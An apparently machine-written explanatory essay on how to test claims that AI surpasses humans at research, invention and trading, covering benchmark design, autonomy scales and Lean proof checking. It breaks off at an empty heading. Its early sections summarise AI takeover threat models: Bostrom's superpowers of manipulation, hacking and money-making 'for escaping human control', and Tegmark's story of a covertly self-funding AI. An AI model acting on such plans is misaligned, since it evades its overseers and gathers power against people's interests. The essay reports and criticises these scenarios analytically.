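# How to judge whether AI outperforms humans at research, patents and financial markets

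## What the claim is and why these three examples are used

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect, usually a machine, that far outperforms humans in almost every domain of interest. Nobody has built one, so people who warn about it tend to describe it through feats that readers can picture. Three common examples are doing better research than scientists, inventing more than inventors, and beating the financial markets.

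The three examples come from a newspaper article. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, three physicists and a computer scientist (Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, 2014) asked readers of the *Independent* to imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders" and developing weapons that people could not understand. The first phrase gives the example of financial markets, and the second gives both research and patents, because discovery and invention are separate jobs.

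The four argued that no law of physics forbids an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They introduced the feats with the words "one can imagine", so the claim is about what is possible. They gave no date and did not name a comparison group, meaning the humans the machine has to beat, who might be typical professionals or the best institution in the world. They also did not say how much help the machine may have, or which proxies (countable stand-ins such as papers, patents or profits) would settle the matter. "Outsmarting financial markets" could therefore describe a program that beat the average fund for one year or one that beat every fund for twenty.

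That vagueness does little harm in a short article meant to get people worried. Three of the four were also connected to the cause. They named the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as one of the few places doing serious work on the problem, and the Centre lists Hawking, Russell and Tegmark as its advisors on its page for *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, the same article under another title. The vagueness becomes a problem when somebody presents a new result as what the four had in mind.

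### Good's machine and Bostrom's definition

The self-improvement step comes from the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he described a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a better one again. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

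People now quote Good mostly for the proviso, but he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building the machine early. His argument for an intelligence explosion requires a machine that is good at designing machines. A machine that outdid every chemist would be very useful, but the argument gives no reason to expect that it would start one.

Most people now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, he tentatively defined it as any intellect that, in the wording given in *AI as IA* (2025), "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a reply to Bostrom's argument, calls the definition "provocative but fuzzy". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom uses three different conceptions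 of intelligence, including the ability to do most of the cognitive tasks humans can do and a quantity measurable along a single dimension. If intelligence is the ability to do many tasks, a machine that beats the market has shown that it can do one of them. If intelligence is a single quantity, as much of the excitement over individual results assumes, the same success is a measure of the machine's general ability, and one would expect it to succeed at research and invention too.

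Bostrom also distinguished three forms that superintelligence could take. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's 2014 guide to that chapter of his book, describes them roughly as follows; the research tasks here are illustrations.

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. It might re-run the statistics of a published study, a job any trained researcher could do in a week, in a few seconds. The outside world would seem very slow to it, and a cell culture would still take days to grow.
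- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and suits work that splits into parts. Reading fifty thousand papers for every mention of one drug's side effects is a task of this kind.
- A quality superintelligence can do things that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things other animals cannot. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the old conjecture about prime numbers, would be a case if it turned on an idea no human could form.

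Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each is good at from the start. They have the same "indirect reach" because any of them could eventually build the others.

It is unclear whether more minds bring more discovery in the collective form. One member of the reading group counted the entries on four lists of significant advances and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. By that count, adding scientists had added almost nothing. The tally was unpublished and posted in a comment thread, so it deserves little weight as a measurement, but it started a useful argument. The member blamed organisation, saying that scientists cannot absorb or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Someone who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, disagreed because experiments in that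 field had become harder. Many people could do the early ones, but a few years later a publishable result required a stack of flawless sheets, precisely placed wires, and the removal of the material underneath without leaving a mark.

The two explanations have different implications for machines. If the bottleneck is attention, copies of one program that share their memories might overcome it. But if the easy discoveries are made first, a million copies would reach the same hard problems that people did, only sooner.

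### The six superpowers

Bostrom's book also lists what he called "cognitive superpowers", the skills that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, the reading group's guide to that chapter, lists six and explains how each would be used. The last column shows where the feats from the 2014 article fit among them.

| Superpower | What the AI would use it for | Feats that belong here |
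|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence | Research on AI itself |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals, overcoming opposition | None |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, gaining support | Out-manipulating leaders |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping control | None |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport | Research, patents, new weapons |
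| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on a takeover | Trading |

Research and patents share a row in Bostrom's table because he was interested in what an AI could build, and it hardly matters for that whether the knowledge ends up in a journal or a patent. Trading is one of many ways to be economically productive. Bostrom called a skill a superpower only if the AI would substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI that outperformed the best hedge fund, or all of them by a little, would still lack the superpower.

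### From knowledge to money to computing power

These examples appear in accounts of catastrophe because each one supplies something the others need. Research produces knowledge, and a patent on an invention that uses it gives the owner the legal right to stop others from making or selling that invention for a limited time. Sales, licences and successful trading bring in money, which buys computing power that can run more research.

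In *Superintelligence* (2009), an essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom explained why research is central. He wrote that every invention and theory so far has had to pass through a human brain, and that human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilization develops. A machine that did the thinking would lift that limit for every field at once.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) give a rough estimate of the growth in "effective compute", the amount of computing available after allowing for better algorithms. Each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware about 2.5 times, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3 times. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10 times a year, and they warn that every factor is uncertain. Money accounts for the 2.5, and research accounts for most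 of the rest. Without the growth in spending, the product drops to 4.5. An AI that could earn its own hardware budget and improve its own algorithms would contribute to growth through both money and research.

It is harder to say how much the extra computing will improve AI's abilities. If each step in ability needs exponentially more computing, then exponential growth in computing gives only linear progress. Genewein and colleagues ask whether AI's contribution to research will outpace the rising effort that each new result requires, and they do not claim to know. Good's argument leaves this question out. It works only if each machine can find the next improvement, but a run of improvements can also slow down and stop.

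The most detailed account of this circle is fictional. Tegmark, who co-wrote the 2014 article, opened his book *Life 3.0* with it, and Nautilus magazine reprinted it as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). A secretive team inside a company, the Omegas, builds an AI named Prometheus. Because the team believes Good's argument, it makes Prometheus very good at programming AI systems, though mediocre at most other things. Prometheus redesigns itself several times in a day. To raise money, the team sets it to work on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where every dollar spent on cloud computing brings back more than two. The money doubles every eight hours until it reaches about a million dollars a day, the most the team can earn there without drawing attention. The team then starts a media company, whose revenue helps to pay for data centres. Prometheus also writes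 research reports, which scientists turn into working technology without knowing where the reports came from. Front companies file large numbers of patent applications around the world. Eventually investment firms notice that their trading algorithms have stopped working, because somebody else always seems to outsmart them.

All three feats appear in the story, though not quite where the 2014 article would lead one to look. The Omegas consider the stock market early on but drop the idea, because new rules on derivatives limit what they can do and because even returns far better than other investors get would fall short of what they can earn by selling products. Patents also have a limited role. A patent publishes the invention, and the Omegas keep their best computer hardware secret and use it only to upgrade Prometheus. Tegmark invented the plot and the numbers, so the story is no evidence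 that such a plan would work, but it helps show which steps the worry depends on.

Several people have doubted those steps. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a review of Bostrom's book that the reading group discussed, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if the right comparison were an elephant and a mouse. In the same discussion, one commenter worried about an AI that traded its way to trillions of dollars and gave its owners the means to build something more general. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it allowed that. The reply has some merit, because money in a brokerage account is a claim that other people have to honour, and they might stop. It is less convincing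 if the owner spends the money on computers as it comes in, as the Omegas do.

The same abilities also recur in these accounts for a more general reason. Bostrom also listed "instrumental values", which would be useful to an agent almost whatever its final goals were. *Don't Fear the Reaper* points out how closely these match the superpowers. Technology research corresponds to a value Bostrom called technological perfection, and intelligence amplification corresponds to cognitive enhancement. Resource acquisition is also on the list, and trading is an obvious way to acquire resources. On this view, an AI could pursue both science and money without caring about either for its own sake.

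### Helping, doing it alone, and surpassing

People discussing these feats often confuse three claims: that AI helps people do a task, that AI does the task alone, and that AI does it better than any human institution. In the search for a new battery material, a chemist who asks a chatbot to summarise the literature is getting help. A system would be doing the task alone if it chose the problem, proposed the compounds, directed the tests and checked the results, with nobody correcting it. To surpass human institutions, it would also have to consistently find better materials than the best laboratories do.

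Autonomy is how much of the work a system does without human help, and it is separate from the quality of the work. A machine can write a whole paper unaided and the paper can still be poor. It is also possible for a team of people with a machine to outperform every laboratory in the world even though the machine could not do the work without them. Prometheus is an example of this second case, since it relied on hired engineers to build and test its designs, and teaching them was the slowest step.

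Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence by autonomy. A system would qualify once it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans. They rejected this definition, partly because the standard might be far too high and partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results that people found worthwhile.

The definition they kept is much more precise than Bostrom's. An artificial superintelligence must at least reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so in a tenth of the time or less. The experts' work amounts to hundreds of thousands of person-years, about what a whole specialised research field puts in over a decade. They can use only the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could first build a superintelligence and then have it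 solve the problem. The system has to outperform the experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

The older standards differ from one another. Good asked for a machine that beats any single person. Bostrom's definition mentions only "humans", and his superpowers require more than the rest of civilization combined. The same result in one field can meet Good's standard and fall far short of the other two.

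The phrase "virtually all" also separates a general superintelligence from a system that excels in one domain. Bostrom allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, far beyond humans at one kind of thinking and useless outside it. Genewein and colleagues exclude such systems from their definition, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. Their definition would also exclude a program that beat every fund on Wall Street but could do nothing else. They describe current AI models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to count even as AGI, which they define as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

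The inference also fails in the other direction. A superintelligence might not beat the market by much, because some of what it would need to predict may be unpredictable. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, draws on research into where human expertise develops and where it does not. The paper lists mathematicians and physicists among the professions that perform well, and stockbrokers among those that perform badly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein traced such differences to "validity", meaning stable links between the cues a person can see and what happens next, and they put the future value of individual stocks among the domains with almost none. Their finding concerns human intuition, and Sotala thinks that AI might master some domains that now defeat people. Still, research and trading are different sorts of test,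 because a mathematician usually fails when the problem is too hard, while a trader may fail because there was no pattern to find.

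## Setting the test before looking at results

Whether an AI system outperforms humans depends on which humans it is compared with, how much help it had, and what counts as a failure. An assessor who decides these things after seeing the results can easily pick a test that the system happens to pass or, if sceptical, one that it happens to fail.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) shows how much results can depend on which attempts are counted. Five AI models were given 68 open conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. The models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with one attempt and a $300 budget per conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. Further attempts outside these rules, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five.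 Astra's success rate was therefore 3% under the original rules, at a cost of about $10,000 per solution, or 7% with every attempt counted, at more than $44,000 per solution.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave 3% as the score because it came from the rules that applied to every model. Those rules excluded Astra's most striking result, the disproof of a 1931 conjecture that was probably the oldest open problem Erdős posed. Their software had charged Astra at another model's prices, about half the real ones, so Astra went over budget on many problems, including this one, which cost $405.

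### Whom the system has to beat

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a scale for rating AI systems against people. Above the lowest level, the scale compares a system only with adults who already have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing uses only people fluent in English.

| Level | Performance required |
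|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than every human |

Other definitions use a broader population. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares the machine with a well-educated adult, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Those groups suit a test of general ability but are nearly useless for judging research, because most people in them could not start on the problem and an AI that made any progress would beat them. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and states of health would include babies, which would make "human level" even easier to reach.

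For the three feats, the choice of human comparison depends on what the assessor wants to know. A company deciding whether to give routine analysis to a machine should compare it with a typical professional. An assessor asking whether the machine can do something no person can should compare it with the best individual. For financial markets, the natural comparison is an institution, since a fund combines many people's work with expensive data. The percentile scale does not cover that case, because a system could beat every individual trader and still lose to a firm that employs two hundred of them.

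An open problem avoids the difficulty only if the field has tried to solve it, because then whoever solves it has beaten the whole field. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, on 700 Erdős problems that an online database listed as open. It produced five solutions that seemed to be new. Their experts judged that none of the five would make a research paper on its own, and that the right specialist could easily have solved any of them. For most of these problems, there were almost no human attempts to compare with. Bloom, who runs the database, chose the 68 conjectures in the later test partly to avoid this, and most of them had attracted a great deal of work over several decades.

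### How human comparisons go wrong

After choosing a group, the assessor has to give its members a fair test. For example, *TasteVal* (2026), which measures skill at choosing experiments, paid 24 people with research experience in the area of their task to read the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours. They then worked with the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems under test. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. This is a demanding standard, since there may be no single expert who is best at every task. An assessor who uses the best of several human attempts should also report how many attempts the machine had.

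*TasteVal* did not let its experts use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Whether that restriction is right depends on the question. Morris and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. We would learn little about today's roads by comparing it with a driver who has no modern safety aids. Similarly, if scientists already use AI every day, anyone claiming that a machine can replace them needs to compare it with scientists who use AI.

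Experts can also be bad at the task. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen specialists tried to predict which of two versions of a web page had performed better in 50 real trials. They were right 48.5% of the time, and their majority vote was right in 24 of the 50 trials. A program could outperform these experts with very little skill. An assessor should therefore include a second, very low baseline, such as guessing, to check whether the experts had any skill.

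Small tests cause the opposite mistake. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that when people choose which AI model's output they prefer, inconclusive results often come from too few judgments and do not show that the models are equal. The same applies to comparisons between AI and humans. On 50 yes-or-no questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so "no significant difference from experts" may only mean that the test had too few questions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications and resources they had, and how the developers recruited them. Readers need these details to judge how strong the human baseline is.

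### Who chose, steered and checked

A single label for autonomy tends to hide at least three parts: choosing the problem, steering the work and checking the answer. Morris and colleagues divide autonomy into six levels, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, with AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert in between. Other scales define the top level differently. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a person still brings the question, reviews intermediate results, verifies correctness and decides what to publish. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an AI model for mathematics and search, reserves its top level for AI that also sets the research objectives. It rates AI's role in developing such models at level 4 of 5 for running experiments, but only level 2 for designing the architecture.

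An earlier success of Aletheia's shows why the parts need separate answers. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent worked out a family of constants in arithmetic geometry without human intervention, using methods from a field that the mathematicians who posed the question did not know. Aletheia did not choose the problem, which came out of those mathematicians' own research, and a human wrote the final paper. Feng, Trinh and colleagues rate autonomy and novelty separately, and describe three of Aletheia's Erdős solutions as essentially autonomous and of negligible novelty.

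Most AI activity on the Erdős problems is less independent than that. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries on a public wiki that tracks this activity, and found more entries for collaboration with humans, literature searches and translating proofs into formal language than for AI working alone.

How much autonomy a test should require depends on the claim. A laboratory that wants more discoveries can accept any amount of human help, provided it includes the cost of that help. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires much more autonomy, because each human step would slow the cycle of machines designing better machines to human speed.

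### Attempts, budgets and the cost of checking

In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that with AI results in mathematics, "Successes are announced and failures are not." Reporting the number of attempts fixes this, provided the count includes repeated tries at the same problem. Astra solved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, so those successes look dependable. It solved two others in only one attempt out of three. It also made 172 attempts at 56 more conjectures and solved none of them.

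Even when every attempt is disclosed, the success rate depends on what counts as a success. Aletheia's own checking reduced its 700 problems to 212 candidate solutions, and human graders could give a definite verdict on 200. They found 63 technically correct. Only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask, and eight of those problems already had answers in the literature, which left five new solutions. The success rate is 31.5% for correct proofs among the 200 gradable candidates and 0.7% for new solutions among the 700 problems tried.

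The plan should also set rules for the graders. In *RMA* (2026), a study of mathematics agents, at least three experts judged the solutions to each problem without knowing which system had produced them. A proof counted as correct only if all the experts agreed that it was. If a system had released no solution to a problem, the end-to-end comparison counted that as a failure.

Grading costs money, which headline prices usually don't include. Suppose a system tries 1,000 problems at $500 each and claims 160 solutions, of which 80 are right. An expert needs 40 hours at $100 an hour to check each claim.

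- The attempts cost 1,000 × $500 = $500,000.
- The checks cost 160 × 40 × $100 = $640,000.
- The total is $1,140,000, and dividing by the 80 true successes gives $14,250 each.

With an automatic check at $50 per claim, the checking bill falls to $8,000 and a true success costs $6,350. The general formula is:

cost per true success = (cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed) + (cost per check ÷ share of claims that are right)

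In the example with human checking, a true success costs $500 ÷ 0.08 plus $4,000 ÷ 0.5, or $6,250 + $8,000 = $14,250. False claims therefore add a lot to the cost when people do the checking. If the system made 400 claims and still had only 80 right, a true success would cost $26,250 with experts and $6,500 with the automatic check.

The formula also allows a comparison with people. At $100 an hour, $14,250 buys 142.5 hours of the expert's time. If the expert could solve such a problem in less time than that, including hours spent on failed attempts, it would be cheaper for the laboratory not to use the machine. With automatic checking, the threshold falls to 63.5 hours.

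However, an automatic check may not cover everything the expert did. Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether a solution had already been published and whether it addressed the intended question, and formal verification helps with neither. If an expert spent ten more hours on each of the 80 correct solutions, the $6,350 would become $7,350.

### Breadth, and answers that already exist

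*Defining AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two ways to measure breadth. One, used by Morris and colleagues, sets a minimum standard that the system must reach across the tasks. The other considers how many tasks the system has mastered and how varied they are. Under a minimum standard, excellent algebra can't make up for very poor chemistry, which matters if the claim is that a machine does better research than scientists in general. Counting tasks gives credit for partial range, but the count can mislead when the tasks are similar. For example, seven of Adamczewski and Bloom's problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two different pairs of numbers have the same sum. They think one insight is unlikely to solve all seven, but if it did, the score would rise by about ten percentage points. The wider record is also uneven. In a list of 50 AI claims about open mathematical problems, *The Gold Rush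 in AI4Math* (2026) found that 14 explicitly involved Erdős.

The assessor also has to ask whether the system could have seen the answers in training. Open problems have no known solution to copy, but they may be far too hard or even impossible to settle. Problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published are certainly solvable and of known difficulty, though only a few are available at a time.

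A problem may be listed as open only because nobody had noticed an existing solution. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports published solutions to ten Erdős problems that the database had not marked as solved. Aletheia's answer to problem 397 looked original until people noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one in the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Feng and colleagues searched the agent's reasoning and found no sign that it had copied a published solution, but they could not rule out that it had absorbed one in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism". Using known methods is different from copying a known answer. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes problem 728, which AI also solved, as open but minor and within reach of existing techniques.

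An AI research system can include a check for earlier answers. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that was told to find an open problem and improve on the best known result. It ran unattended for an hour and 42 minutes and cost $9.86. It was on course to claim it had beaten a record of 215, but its audit step found that a better solution was already public, so the run produced nothing new.

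### A test without a score

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, has a way to recognise superiority without a benchmark. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, defines a system as epistemically efficient relative to you, in some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. The system can still be wrong. A superintelligence might not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you should not be able to say in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning as you and would already have corrected the estimate.

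In chemistry, the system might estimate 200 measurements that nobody has made yet, assigning equal probability to the true value being above or below each estimate. Before the results arrive, a group of chemists writes "too high" or "too low" beside each estimate. Guessing would get about 100 right, and luck would rarely take them past 115. If they get 130, they know something that the system didn't use. The system then does the same with the chemists' estimates. If it can predict their errors but they can't predict its errors, it is better at this task than they are. This comparison doesn't require anyone to decide what score counts as human level.

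The words "relative to you" matter because the test is only as good as the critics who take part. Somebody who knows no chemistry could not predict even a bad system's errors.

Arbital's closest existing example is the short-term price of heavily traded shares. Arbital treats anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly moves in these prices as mistaken. An AI that earned an excess return, meaning more profit than its level of risk would ordinarily earn, would have found pricing errors whose direction it could predict, so the market would not be efficient relative to that AI.

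A system is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way to reach its goals. A modern chess program is instrumentally efficient relative to most people, so when it makes a move that looks strange to them, they should conclude that the move is good. Arbital argues that companies do not meet this standard, because outsiders often recognise a company's mistakes years before it corrects them.

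One commenter on the entry objected that hardly anything important depends on a machine being smarter than people in every way. A system could be dangerous or extremely valuable even if it makes mistakes that people can spot. The reply was that efficiency is indeed often a stronger assumption than an argument needs. The objection seems right, so a system that fails this test could still be better than scientists at a great deal of research.

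### Papers, patents and profits

Counting papers, patents or profits is much easier than running any of these tests, but each count is a proxy. The number of papers is evidence of research because scientists have mostly had to do research to get published. Patents are evidence of invention for a similar reason, and a trader who makes money may be good at forecasting prices. When a count becomes the target, people or machines can look for easier ways to raise it, and it becomes weaker evidence of research, invention or forecasting skill. Economists call this Goodhart's law.

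A system aiming for more papers could split one finding into five. One aiming for more patents could file dozens of small variations on a device that nobody intends to build. A trader can raise profits for a while by taking more risk, even though the money is real. Arbital mentions people who earn steady money by selling options, contracts that can oblige the seller to pay out heavily if prices move sharply. Their income looks like skill until they lose it all in such a move.

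Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, once proposed testing AI by giving it $100,000 and asking it to make $1 million within several months. Morris and colleagues liked the task's complexity but warned that aiming only at profit could encourage harmful behaviour. The test is also a weak measure because, if enough copies of a system made reckless bets, one would probably reach $1 million. This is another reason to ask how many attempts there were.

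### How quickly each field gives an answer

Assessors fall back on proxies partly because direct evidence can be slow or unreliable. The fields differ a great deal in this respect.

| Source of feedback | Speed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Usually seconds to hours | The proof follows from the formal statement | Whether the statement is the intended one, and whether the result is new |
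| Laboratory experiment | Days to years | What happened in this test | Whether chance or a fault produced the result |
| Patent examination | Usually years | Whether the application met the examiner's legal tests | Whether the invention works well or anyone wants it |
| Trading record | Gains and losses appear at once, evidence of skill takes years | How much the account gained or lost | Whether skill, luck or hidden risk was responsible |

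Fast checking helps the system as well as the assessor. A program working with a proof checker can submit a faulty proof, use the reported error to correct it and try again many times in a day, while a chemist's robot may have to wait a week for the result of one experiment.

A test's reliability matters more as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a laboratory test wrongly reports success for 5% of ideas that do not work. A system that submits 1,000 such ideas will get about 50 false successes, and two or three of those would also pass a second round of tests. A sound proof checker, by contrast, would reject every faulty proof, however many were submitted. False successes are harder to catch in trading than in the laboratory, because nobody can rerun last year's market to see whether a strategy would work again.

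## Checking a claimed result in mathematics

Mathematics is the easiest of these fields to judge, because a computer can check any proof written in Lean. Between September and November 2026, AI companies claimed to have solved several of the most famous open problems. Most arguments over those claims are about what a Lean check covers.

### How Lean checks a proof

According to a Hindustan Times article, Microsoft developed the Lean language in the early 2010s to verify that software works as intended, and mathematicians soon began using it for proofs.

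For example, an author who claims that the sum of two even numbers is even first states the claim exactly: if a = k + k and b = m + m for some whole numbers k and m, then a + b = n + n for some whole number n. The author must then prove it, and it is enough to choose n = k + m and show, from the rules for rearranging sums, that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m).

A small piece of code called the kernel checks each step of this proof and accepts it only if a fixed set of logical rules allows it. If the author had offered n = k × m, no sequence of legal steps would connect the two sides, so the kernel would reject whatever the author wrote. People rarely write every step themselves. They use helper programs, and now AI models, to fill in the details. Mistakes by these helpers do little harm because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

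The kernel itself could have a bug. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, stresses that the kernel is small and that users can export a proof and check it with other programs. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

But the kernel can't check whether the author wrote down the right claim. Suppose someone writing the proof about even numbers carelessly allowed k to be a fraction. Then every whole number would count as even, including 3, which equals 1.5 + 1.5. The kernel would still accept the proof, although the theorem would be worthless.

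### Four criteria and the errors they exclude

In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria to the autumn's best-known claim. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematical definitions and proofs, which other authors can build on. The criteria had appeared on the Xena Project blog eight days before the proof did, so nobody had chosen them to suit it.

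| Criterion | Error it excludes |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | The author has proved a different claim under a famous name |
| The code compiles | The proof is broken, or works only on the author's computer |
| The code proves that statement | The right statement is in the library, but the proof is of something else |
| Independent checkers accept the proof | A gap, an extra assumption or a bug in Lean has let a false proof through |

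The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who think they have proved something, gives examples of each error. Someone can easily write a complicated-looking statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" when it does not state the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib therefore has its own statements of several famous conjectures, which its maintainers have checked against the originals.

A Lean project can compile without errors even if the build never checked the main theorem, so the theorem has to be in a file that the build process reads. The author also has to supply a complete project that fixes the version of every component, because Lean changes every month.

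Even if the library contains the right statement, the proof may be of a different one. Lean lets users redefine basic concepts, including the whole numbers and addition, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem may mean something else. Beginners also sometimes define a statement, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and think they have proved it.

An author can skip a step in a Lean proof with the command "sorry", and the code will still compile. The author can also add a false axiom, from which anything follows. Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on, and the list should include none beyond the three standard ones.

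### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Some of the places where it equals zero are easy to find. The rest lie in a vertical strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2.

The positions of the zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A formula estimates how many primes there are below a number x, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most roughly the square root of x. For example, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below 10²⁴, and the error would be at most roughly 10¹².

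On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had found a proof. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more than people have ever written, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI, reports that he had the result on 16 November and did not share Claude's attempts to explain it in ordinary prose, which came to over 250,000 pages.

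The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Their checks followed the four criteria.

- They used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which experts in number theory had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the library, and all of them produced the same exported proof.
- Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and depended only on Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could change its meaning. Two independent tools confirmed that his theorem was identical to it.
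- Lean's own kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound. The export is plain data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

This is very strong evidence. Before the certification, James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist, was already 98 or 99 percent confident in the result, according to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. His remaining worry was whether the code proved the intended statement, which the third check addresses. Alpöge also claims a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions, but the communities' certificate mentions only the original.

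#### Who did the work

Alpöge chose the problem, which he calls a lifelong fascination. Quanta Magazine reports that his expertise played a major part in repeated attempts to get closer to a proof. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Alpöge writes that Claude far outpaced him near the end. All of this comes from his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude, but he had little reason to play down his own part.

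The result therefore shows what an expert and a machine can do together. It isn't evidence that Claude would have found the proof on its own, given only the hypothesis. It also doesn't give a success rate, which would require counting the other problems that Anthropic's mathematicians tried in the same way.

#### What nobody understands yet

Alpöge admitted that he had published before mastering much of the mathematics around the argument. Filippo Nuccio, a French number theorist, looked at the code and wrote that it basically contains all the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge expects others to simplify it quickly, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that researchers have started on shorter versions.

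Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet know why. Most already believed it, and wanted a proof largely for the new ideas they expected it to contain. Understanding AI judges that this proof is too long and rough to tell whether it contains any.

#### The prize and the rival draft

The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 for a solution to each problem on its list, but the list can lag behind what mathematicians have proved. Under rules it revised in 2018, the institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a recognised outlet, two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. A proof available only as a Lean library and a note on the author's website would not yet qualify, so the problem could stay on the list for years even if nobody doubted the proof.

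Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a 900-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on the hypothesis for almost 12 years without AI. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible, with no major gaps, and said its approach was completely different. Masullo said it was not ready to submit. Vakil later reported that several people, with help from AI, had found possible problems in the argument, which Masullo will have to address.

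TechRadar describes both proofs as unconfirmed. That is fair to Masullo's draft, which nobody has finished checking, but too cautious about Alpöge's. If Masullo's draft is correct, one person working alone will have proved the same theorem at about the same time as an expert with Claude, and the case that machines have surpassed human mathematicians will look weaker.

### The October release

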